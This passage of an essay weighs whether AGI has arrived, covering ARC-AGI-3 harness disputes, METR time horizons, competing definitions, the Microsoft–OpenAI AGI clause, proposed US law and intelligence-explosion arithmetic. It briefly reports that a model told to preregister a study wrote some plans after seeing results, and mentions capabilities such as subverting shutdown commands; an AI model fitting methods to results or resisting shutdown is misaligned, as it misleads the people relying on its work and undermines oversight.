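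The society concluded that the published evidence does not yet show Astra to be AGI. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* explains that the society separated direct tests of Astra from results of earlier systems, from estimates, and from abilities for which it found no comparable test. Its conclusion is therefore based largely on a lack of tests, some of which Astra might pass if they were run.

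Where direct scores exist, they vary widely by type of work. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which contains very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Astra scored 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which requires carrying a business process through several applications. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 61, the same as its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, on a combined index of many tests from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, and that it dropped in the rankings on workplace tasks from 44 occupations.

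### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

Much of the argument about Astra has centred on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's puzzle benchmark. A player gets a simple turn-based game without instructions and must work out by experiment what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every one. The score also depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people who finished the level, so finding a solution by chance after hundreds of moves earns little. When the foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026).

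The same Astra model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to the model. A harness is the software that shows a model each new screen and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the earlier part of a long session.

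In July, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%, so a score of 100% is far above an ordinary person's. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, reports a larger jump for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%. That figure is partly an advertisement, but it also suggests that the harness affects the score.

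ARC Prize replied that a shared setup keeps the comparison between companies fair, as The Decoder reported, and it expects a future AGI to solve the games under those conditions. People taking the test keep their train of thought between moves, so 99.9% is the better guide to what Astra can do in use, though 62.7% is better for comparing it with its rivals. The detailed results also suggest that Astra was limited more by a lack of memory than by a lack of reasoning. It scored 96.7% on the adapted harness with its extra reasoning switched off, while its score on the standard one ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the setting.

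Later models have scored higher on the standard setup. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

ARC Prize says that a perfect score is not proof of AGI. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Still, the result is stronger evidence than most benchmarks give, because Astra had never seen the games and so could not have been trained on the answers. With the adapted harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had wrongly predicted that this kind of efficiency would continue to separate people from machines.

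### What the proofs show

The most impressive evidence of ability comes from mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for decades. It states that if a network stays in one piece whichever single link is cut, then some set of loops together runs along every link exactly twice. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. An unreleased model found the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check.

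Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first point doesn't really count against Astra being AGI, because AGI only has to match people. The second is hard to reconcile with AI systems finding proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for decades, although Goertzel was talking about Astra and a different model solved Navier–Stokes. The AGI Society similarly argues that abilities spread across several systems don't amount to one general system.

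However, a proof shows depth in one field, which isn't enough to make a system general. Mathematics is also unusually easy to train for, because developers improve models by rewarding success, and this works best where a computer can check the result, as it can with a proof or a program. A computer can't check whether a research question was worth asking. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the critic Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but expected it to do best in checkable fields and to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks.

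The evidence for breadth is more ordinary, and to my mind more persuasive.

 

The same general-purpose models that write proofs also draft legal documents, lay out circuit boards, build websites and fill in spreadsheets, without anyone having to build a new system for each job. Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that language made this range possible, because there is no fixed limit to what one can ask a language model to do.

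### Half the time, or four times in five

A system that can attempt many tasks is less useful if it often fails at them. METR measures reliability by timing skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimating each model's chance of success on tasks of a given length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this length measures how hard a task is, and that the model usually works several times faster than a person.

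Requiring more reliability shortens the horizon. In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes, but an 80% horizon of only 1 hour 3 minutes. METR (2026) later corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Even after that correction, the model's 80% horizon is roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon. Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in the spring, reached an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026). METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

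An 80% success rate is still low for most jobs. A ten-step project with an 80% chance of success at each step would succeed about 11% of the time if nobody corrected the errors. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Trying again doesn't always help. On tasks about as long as its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

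METR's tasks are also tidier than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports success rates on real research tasks inside the company. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

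*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, estimates from such data that at 80% reliability, AI can handle tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give figures 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to the work. Naam accepts that an expert who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster, which would leave a gap of three or four times. That is still large, but the rapid rise in OpenAI's own figures is just as important for predicting what these systems will be able to do in a year.

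### Learning that ends with the session

Current models mostly don't get better at a job over days of practice, as people usually do, because their parameters stay fixed once training ends. A model retains what it picks up during a task only in the text it is working with. While playing ARC-AGI-3, Astra invented a compact notation to keep track of objects, rules and plans, which ARC Prize found more precise than anything earlier models had produced. Huxiu points out that Astra discards each notation after use and can't build on it in later tasks. Even Forrester's analysts, who call Astra AGI, concede that its learning is confined to one session.

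Users can work around this by having a model write notes for its successor, but the method has limits. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, Astra could pass itself any notes it chose, yet it scored more than a third lower than when it kept its reasoning. So an AI employee with excellent notes may not be equivalent to one with a year's experience.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, has a related complaint that in effect applies Chollet's measure. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than current models have and would learn much better.

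### Judgement and "jagged AGI"

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Marcus's prediction has held up so far. In a cruder example from business, an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months, according to Huxiu.

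Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried out Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November and described the results in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that one can do with a computer, and set it four very different challenges:

- **Hardware.** Mollick asked Fable to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a games console. There were no public instructions that he knew of, so it read the code of the apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the keys and knob, and wrote six playable games at the first attempt.
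- **Business.** He asked for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas, chose a service that tells equipment sellers about upcoming public projects, and read the agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped before launch, so he never found out whether Fable could run the business.
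- **Literature.** Fable rebuilt a famously hard course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with material on all 35 major works. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. Fable fixed such problems in minutes once he pointed them out, but did not notice them itself.
- **Research.** Fable chose its own question and estimated that company registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1. Mollick rated the paper above what he would expect from second-year PhD students. It was also 182 pages long, because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything.

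Fable failed to preregister the study, which was a more serious fault than the research paper's length and would worry a student's supervisor more than clumsy prose. Mollick had told it to preregister, meaning to record its hypothesis and methods publicly in advance so that it could not fit them to the results. It wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results.

Mollick concluded that Fable is "almost" AGI, or what he calls jagged AGI, meaning that it is well above most experts at some parts of a task and well below them at others. His tests are one person's trials with no human comparison group, and he is an expert judge of only some of them. But they cover the open-ended work that benchmarks mostly leave out. They also show that the gaps have changed, since Fable's weak points were taste, knowing when to stop and noticing its own mistakes, and these are harder for a user to spot than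 a wrong date.

Mollick's definition leaves out physical work, where there is less evidence that AI systems are general. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Sorting parts is useful, but it is a single task and requires much less generality than making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

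### Which definitions current systems meet

Shane Legg, who proposed the name AGI, does not seem to think that it has arrived, since he still gives odds on when it will. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. By minimal AGI he means roughly a system that can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can.

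Current systems are general in their range of tasks, but they don't meet most definitions that also require reliability, lasting learning or independence. People who use different definitions will go on disagreeing about whether AGI is here however capable the systems become. The disagreement therefore doesn't prove that AGI isn't here, although Huxiu argues that it does because nobody would dispute the real thing.

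| Definition | Do current systems meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An open-ended range of tasks through language (Agüera y Arcas) | Yes | Models do many things that nobody trained them to do |
| "Emerging AGI", level 1 (Morris and colleagues) | Yes | They at least match unskilled people across a wide range of non-physical tasks |
| "Competent AGI", level 2 (Morris and colleagues) | Undecided | No standard test exists, and results vary greatly by task |
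| As good as most experts at most intellectual computer tasks (Mollick) | Almost | Taste and self-correction lag behind |
| Acquiring any human skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | Undecided | Astra matched people in short games, but its learning ends with the session |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Undecided | It has no pass mark, and nobody can compute the score |
| A profile across ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Undecided | It has no pass mark, and good tests are missing for several faculties |
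| Minimal AGI (Legg) | No, judging by Legg's forecast | Legg gives odds on its arrival before 2028 |
| A well-educated adult's abilities in all ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No | Models don't store new long-term memories as people do |
| Eight of ten set tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | No, as of September 2026 | Marcus knew of no AI that had completed one |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | No | Agents still fail too often at long, multi-step work |
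| Usable in nearly any industrial or military role that needs a human mind (Gubrud) | No | Physical and open-ended work remain weak |
| Matching the most competent humans in every cognitive domain (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum) | No | Models do worse than people at some tasks that need judgement |

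## Are the three tiers really separate stages?

Developers can increase an AI system's breadth or its skill without increasing the other. The claim that AI advances in stages, from narrow to general to superintelligent, implies that a system at a later stage should be better than one at an earlier stage. But the first chatbots that could discuss chess, cookery and contract law arrived about 25 years after Deep Blue, and they were not as good at any of these as Deep Blue was at chess.

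Narrow AI continues to be useful after general AI begins. A chatbot connected to a chess program can play superhuman chess by passing on the program's moves, so a general system may get some of its best results from narrow ones.

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who wrote *Keep the Future Human*, argues that there is no "human level" for AI to reach. People differ enormously in how well they do each kind of thinking, and abilities that go together in people needn't go together in a machine. He still uses the three tiers but divides the middle one into four grades: general-purpose, human-competitive, expert-competitive and full AGI. Full AGI, such as the system that runs his imagined research hospital, is already superhuman in breadth.

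### Why nobody can date the crossing

Jagged capability blurs the line between narrow and general AI. Suppose that general work takes ten abilities, and that AI reaches expert level in one more of them each year. A definition of AGI that requires five abilities is met in year five, and one that requires all ten is met in year ten, though progress in those years is no different from progress in any other. By year ten, the system has had nine years to pull ahead of experts in the ability it mastered first. Under a strict definition, AGI therefore arrives late and is already superhuman at many things.

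General AI could still arrive as a distinct stage if one missing ability were holding back all the others. Lasting memory may be that ability, because current models can't build up years of experience in a job, which limits them on almost every kind of long project. An advance that fixed this might improve a system at thousands of tasks within months, and people might reasonably remember it as the moment when AI became general. Nobody knows whether the remaining gaps have one cause or many, and whether general AI is a separate stage depends more on that than on any definition.

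### Three forms of superintelligence

Superintelligence looks easier to recognise than AGI, because it has to beat the best people by a wide margin. But in his 2014 book, Bostrom describes three ways it could do that.

A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom has in mind far more than ten times faster. At 10,000 times human speed, a mind could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many fields, far exceeds that of anything today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, much as people are smarter than chimpanzees. Bostrom thought any of the three could eventually develop the other two.

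A developer with a human-level system and enough computers can get some way towards speed and collective superintelligence without making the system any cleverer. Suppose a company trains a system that equals one human expert in any field it works in, then runs 100,000 copies, each at ten times human speed. If each copy works the same hours as a person, about 2,000 a year, together they do a million expert-years of work annually. Running them for all 8,760 hours in the year would raise that to about 4.4 million. For comparison, UNESCO counted nearly nine million full-time-equivalent researchers worldwide in 2018.

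Whether these copies are AGI or superintelligence depends on the definition. No copy is smarter than an expert, so none meets Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence, and ten times human speed is too slow to count as speed superintelligence. Together they might be a collective superintelligence, since no existing organisation can put a million experts on one project and move them all to another field the next day. They would still not meet the minimum for superintelligence in *Keep the Future Human*, which requires cleverer and faster copies.

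Whether AGI and superintelligence are separate stages depends on whether we judge one copy of a model or all the copies running together. The number of copies a company can run depends on how many computers it has. A rival with the same model that could run only ten copies would have AGI but not superintelligence. Training a large model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company that had just trained its first AGI could probably run a great many copies straight away. The top two tiers may therefore arrive at almost the same time, at least for work that can be divided among many copies.

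### What a million expert-years can't buy

Some work can't be divided among copies. A project might need 1,000 expert-years, ten of which consist of steps that each depend on the one before. At ten times human speed, those ten years take one year. The fleet can do the other 990 expert-years in under nine hours, so doubling the number of copies would save only about four hours out of a year. Neither faster copies nor more of them would shorten a medical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

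Copies also share blind spots. If 101 independent people each have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 101 copies each have the same 60% chance but all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, the same as one copy. Real copies fall somewhere in between because their answers are partly random. METR found that GPT-5 always failed at a third of the tasks near its time horizon, which suggests that many failures would persist however many times it tried.

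Making many attempts helps most when people or computers can easily check the answers. If one attempt in 10,000 at a proof succeeds, 100,000 attempts should produce about ten correct proofs, and a computer can pick them out. But given 100,000 business strategies, people may be unable to tell which is best.

That leaves problems that need an idea no expert would have. In 1999 Kasparov won a four-month game of chess against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move, but the crowd played much better than most of its members could have alone. Human-level minds, in large numbers and over centuries, also produced all the science that people had before AI. So quantity can replace a good deal of quality, but nobody knows how much. The difference between a very large AGI project and a true superintelligence is whatever quality the project's size can't replace.

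### The case for keeping the tiers

The best argument for the tiers is that smooth progress in ability can have abrupt effects. Suppose AI does a share *f* of a research team's work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace. The team's output can then rise by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − *f*), which is ten when AI does 90% of the work and a hundred when it does 99%. Once AI does the last 1%, human labour stops being the limit, and output depends on computers, energy and materials. The last small improvement can therefore matter more than all the earlier ones, and AGI is a convenient name for the point at which AI can do all the work.

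Superintelligence would not be limited to what humans can understand. Given enough time, an expert can check a human-level system's work by following its reasoning. If a system were far more capable than the experts, people could only test its results or use another machine to check them. Aguirre compares dealing with such a system to negotiating with a more advanced civilisation.

Both changes matter a great deal, but neither has to happen in every field at once. Human labour could stop being the limit in translation years before it does in nursing. Biologists already rely on predictions from AlphaFold, a narrow system, without being able to follow how it reaches them. The tiers work better as names for conditions that spread from field to field than as stages that AI as a whole passes through.

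### Alternatives to a ladder

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on molecular manufacturing, doubts that progress has to lead to one general machine. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he expects developers to automate AI research and use it to produce many specialised services. One might translate, another might design circuits, and another might build new services for new tasks. Together they could do everything people wanted at a superhuman level, though no single service would be general or have long-term goals of its own. So far, developers have instead trained one general model and sold it for every purpose. Still, a company that runs such a model in thousands of short sessions, each with a single job, is doing something close to what Drexler described.

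Aguirre proposes separating AGI into the three properties that share its initials: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold has only intelligence. A self-driving car is highly autonomous but does one job, while a chatbot that only answers questions is general but not very autonomous. Aguirre considers the combination of all three the real danger, and wants developers to build powerful tools that lack at least one. This approach is more useful to a regulator than ranking systems by ability, because two equally able systems can carry very different risks. Its weak point is that a developer can easily add autonomy by connecting a model to a web browser and telling it to keep going until it has finished.

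Goldfeder and colleagues, who deny that human intelligence is general, would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to outperform people at any important human task and can also handle tasks people cannot do at all. They would measure it by how quickly it learns a new task, rather than by testing it on an endless list of tasks it can already do. They expect specialized systems to win, because concentrating limited energy and computing power on a few tasks should produce better results than spreading them over many. They point to evolution and markets, where competition tends to reward a close fit to the task.

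Tasks have more in common than that argument implies. Training a model on both law and medicine needn't halve what it learns about each, since both draw on reading, logic and knowledge of people. General language models have done well partly for this reason. The word "important" also raises a problem that Goldfeder and colleagues find in other definitions, because somebody has to decide what counts as important. But their emphasis on adaptation does remove the endpoint, since a system can always learn faster.

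Microsoft's proposal applies the name of the top tier to narrower systems. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who leads the company's AI work, called for "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems that far exceed people in particular domains, such as medical diagnosis, and stay within limits that people set. Such a system would be too narrow to meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, and on Morris and colleagues' grid it would count as superhuman narrow AI, alongside AlphaFold.

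The goal is sensible, since someone who wants a cure for a disease may not need a machine that can also run a company. But such a system may be harder to keep narrow than it sounds. A good diagnostician has to read, hold a conversation and know how people live, and Microsoft's own experimental diagnosis system of 2025 worked by coordinating general-purpose language models.

### A contract that turned on AGI

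Microsoft and OpenAI once made a great deal of money depend on where AGI begins. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and its licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by VentureBeat, the six members of its nonprofit board would decide when a system was AGI. Once they did, Microsoft would have no commercial rights to that system.

The contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (techyes, 2026) reports that the 36-page contract defines AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's charter does. So the contract's definition is just as vague. OpenAI also had an interest in how it judged whether AGI had been reached. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, worried that OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely.

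*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report that, under a later agreement from 2023, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to earn its earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total. Profit is measurable, but it is a poor test of generality, because a narrow system that was very good at selling advertising might pass.

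In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced an agreement with Microsoft under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified it. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. But some of Microsoft's most valuable rights, those to models and products, would now run through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived. The agreement also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI without OpenAI, and Suleyman published his plan for humanist superintelligence the following month.

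The panel's role lasted six months. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison infers from the quoted phrase that the clause no longer applies, and The Decoder reports that it has been removed. Microsoft lost nothing when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era four months after the announcement.

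The companies had other reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers, so this doesn't prove that AGI can't be defined well enough for a contract. But they had strong financial reasons to find a workable definition, and they tried a board, a profit figure and a panel before settling on fixed dates.

### Superintelligence in American law

Lawmakers who want to ban superintelligence also need to define where it begins. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The bill has not become law.

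*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary by Sanders and Casar, counts a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

The wording about human performance describes a fairly undemanding version of AGI. A system only has to match people, and "a broad range" of tasks may be much less than most of them. Some models already on sale could arguably qualify. A statement from Sanders's office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, refers instead to systems that "surpass human intelligence", which is a higher bar. Lawyers would dispute the difference between matching and surpassing, because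 the penalties include prison sentences of up to 20 years for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

The bill also covers systems short of superintelligence. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, a new federal agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle for dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and would supervise the removal of those capabilities. The statement in Gizmodo goes further, saying the bill would outlaw systems with such capabilities. Specific capabilities are a better basis for a law than a tier is, because testers can check for them, for example by trying to shut a system down. They also depend little on the tiers, since a narrow hacking program could carry out a cyberattack.

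President Trump went in the opposite direction and applied the highest tier's name to all AI. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, tells federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" (full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). The stated reason is that today's systems far exceed what the people who coined the old name had in mind.

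Section 3 of the order then gives the new term the old legal meaning. U.S. Code's *Definitions* describes artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Spam filters and Deep Blue both fit that description. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explained the order using the usual three tiers, with superintelligence as a theoretical final step, so its readers saw both meanings in one article.

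*What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, advises companies that the order changes very little for now. The order alters no statute and places no duties on private parties. Trump went further in October, when he called people who still say "Artificial Intelligence" the enemy, and he later said that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new term mandatory. *Can Trump force Americans to call AI 'super intelligence'?*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, replies that the government can set the vocabulary of its own documents but can't impose it on the public or on companies.

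The order's call for a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" could matter more. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose one that reflects the abilities of the newest systems. Arnold & Porter note that only Congress can adopt the definition, and that a broader or narrower one would change which products fall under every law that relies on the current definition. If Congress passed the Sanders and Casar bill and left the order in place, federal agencies would be using the same term for their spam filters and for systems whose builders could go to prison.

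## How fast could general AI lead to superintelligence?

I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to design still better machines, and wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow. The term now means a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so progress keeps speeding up.

AI that designs better AI doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion. For example, a machine might take one year to design a successor 10% better than itself, the successor two years to design one 10% better again, the next four years, and so on. After a century, these machines would have completed six steps, and the latest would be only about 77% better than the first. The improvement would continue forever but keep slowing down.

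### Effort divided by resistance

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the problem as a fraction:

Rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ resistance to improvement

Effort is the amount of skilled design work that goes into a system, and resistance is how much of that work each further gain requires. (Bostrom calls these "optimization power" and "recalcitrance".) Effort grows slowly while people do most of the work, because it takes decades to raise and train a researcher. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system does most of the work on itself, and each improvement adds to the effort that goes into the next one.

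Suppose effort is proportional to the system's ability, which starts at 1 and initially rises by 1 a year. If resistance stays constant, the system improves by 2 a year when its ability reaches 2, and by 4 a year when it reaches 4. Its ability therefore grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. If resistance doubles whenever ability does, the two cancel out and the system keeps gaining 1 a year. Growth is faster than exponential only if resistance falls as the system improves.

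Bostrom thought resistance might fall for a while, for example because a system that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb everything people had written. Language models have already made much of that gain. The larger problem with the fraction is that ability and resistance have no units, so nobody can measure them to work out which case we are in.

### Does each doubling come sooner than the last?

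Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson replaced ability and resistance with things that researchers can at least try to measure. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they ask what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the number of chips stayed the same. Progress would then have to come from software, meaning better algorithms, training data and tools. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work, including AI research.

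The speed depends on a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort (all the research ever done on the problem) doubles. If r is 2, doubling that effort doubles efficiency twice. If r is 0.5, effort has to double twice to double efficiency once.

Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the cumulative total by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the AI researchers are also working twice as fast as they were one doubling ago. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed shows how long each doubling takes compared with the last:

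2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes six months, the results are:

| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work needed, compared with the previous doubling | 1.41 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | 0.71 times | The same | 2 times |
| First five doublings, in months | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 |
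| Time to ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 20 months | 5 years | About 510 years |

Progress speeds up when r is above 1, stays steady when r is exactly 1 and slows down when r is below 1. At r = 2 the doubling times shrink so fast that even an infinite number of them would add up to only 20.5 months. Taken literally, the formula therefore gives infinitely efficient software in less than two years. No real machine could run such software, so something the model leaves out would have to stop the process.

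Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, but progress that isn't speeding up can still be fast. At r = 1, software would still become four times as efficient every year. Even at r = 0.5, progress could be fast at first. If automation cut the first doubling from six months to one, the next three would take two, four and eight months, and software would be 16 times as efficient after 15 months. Each later doubling would again take twice as long as the one before.

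### How large is r?

A rough way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of cumulative research effort. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That is about 1.5 doublings of efficiency a year, with a range of 0.9 to 2.4. If cumulative research effort doubled once a year over the same period, r would be about 1.5, but the range would include values both below and above 1.

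The growth of research effort is even less certain. A count of researchers leaves out changes in their skill and the far greater compute each had for experiments every year. Some of the gains credited to researchers therefore came from chips, which would make r too high for a world with a fixed number of chips. But efficiency figures measure only how much less compute the same AI needs. Better software also makes AI more capable, and leaving that out makes r too low.

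After weighing such corrections, Davidson and Houlden estimated in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. A value of 1.2 meets the definition of an explosion, but a fairly slow one. Each doubling takes 89% as long as the one before, so if the first takes six months, ten take a little over three years.

They also had to guess how much AI would speed up research when it first took over the work. They imagined AI that could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking at 30 times human speed. That is 900 times the labour, but they expected software progress to become only 2 to 32 times faster, because many copies would duplicate one another's work or wait for experiments. Their simulation gave a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress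 into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

They acknowledge that these figures involve a lot of guesswork. Their paper and Eth and Davidson's both rely heavily on the same earlier estimates, by Besiroglu and colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The data show that r could well be above 1, but not that it is.

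### Experiments need compute

The most serious objection is that AI research is partly experimental. Someone with a hundred ideas for improving a model has to train models to find out which ideas work, and that takes chips. A million AI systems doing research on today's chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Suppose research labour grows a thousandfold, compute for experiments stays the same, and the two start out equally important. With an elasticity of 0.5, research output doesn't quite double, because extra thinking adds little without extra experiments. With an elasticity of 1, output rises 32-fold, and with an elasticity of 2, it rises about 266-fold.

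Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their simpler analysis, labour and compute were good substitutes, which leaves room for an explosion. Their other analysis accounted for experiments on the newest models getting more expensive as those models grow, and it found that labour and compute were strong complements, so a shortage of compute would prevent an explosion. Which result applies depends on whether researchers have to experiment on full-size models.

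Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically also reduced the computing power experiments need. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many tests of a given kind. Able researchers can also choose their tests more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. This is a good reply for small experiments, but some methods that work on a small model fail on a large one. The more often that happens, the more research depends on a few very large tests that planning can't replace.

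### Training runs and chip factories

Training a large model takes months, but in the example with r = 2, the fifth doubling takes only six weeks. The AI would therefore be due for replacement before its successor had finished training.

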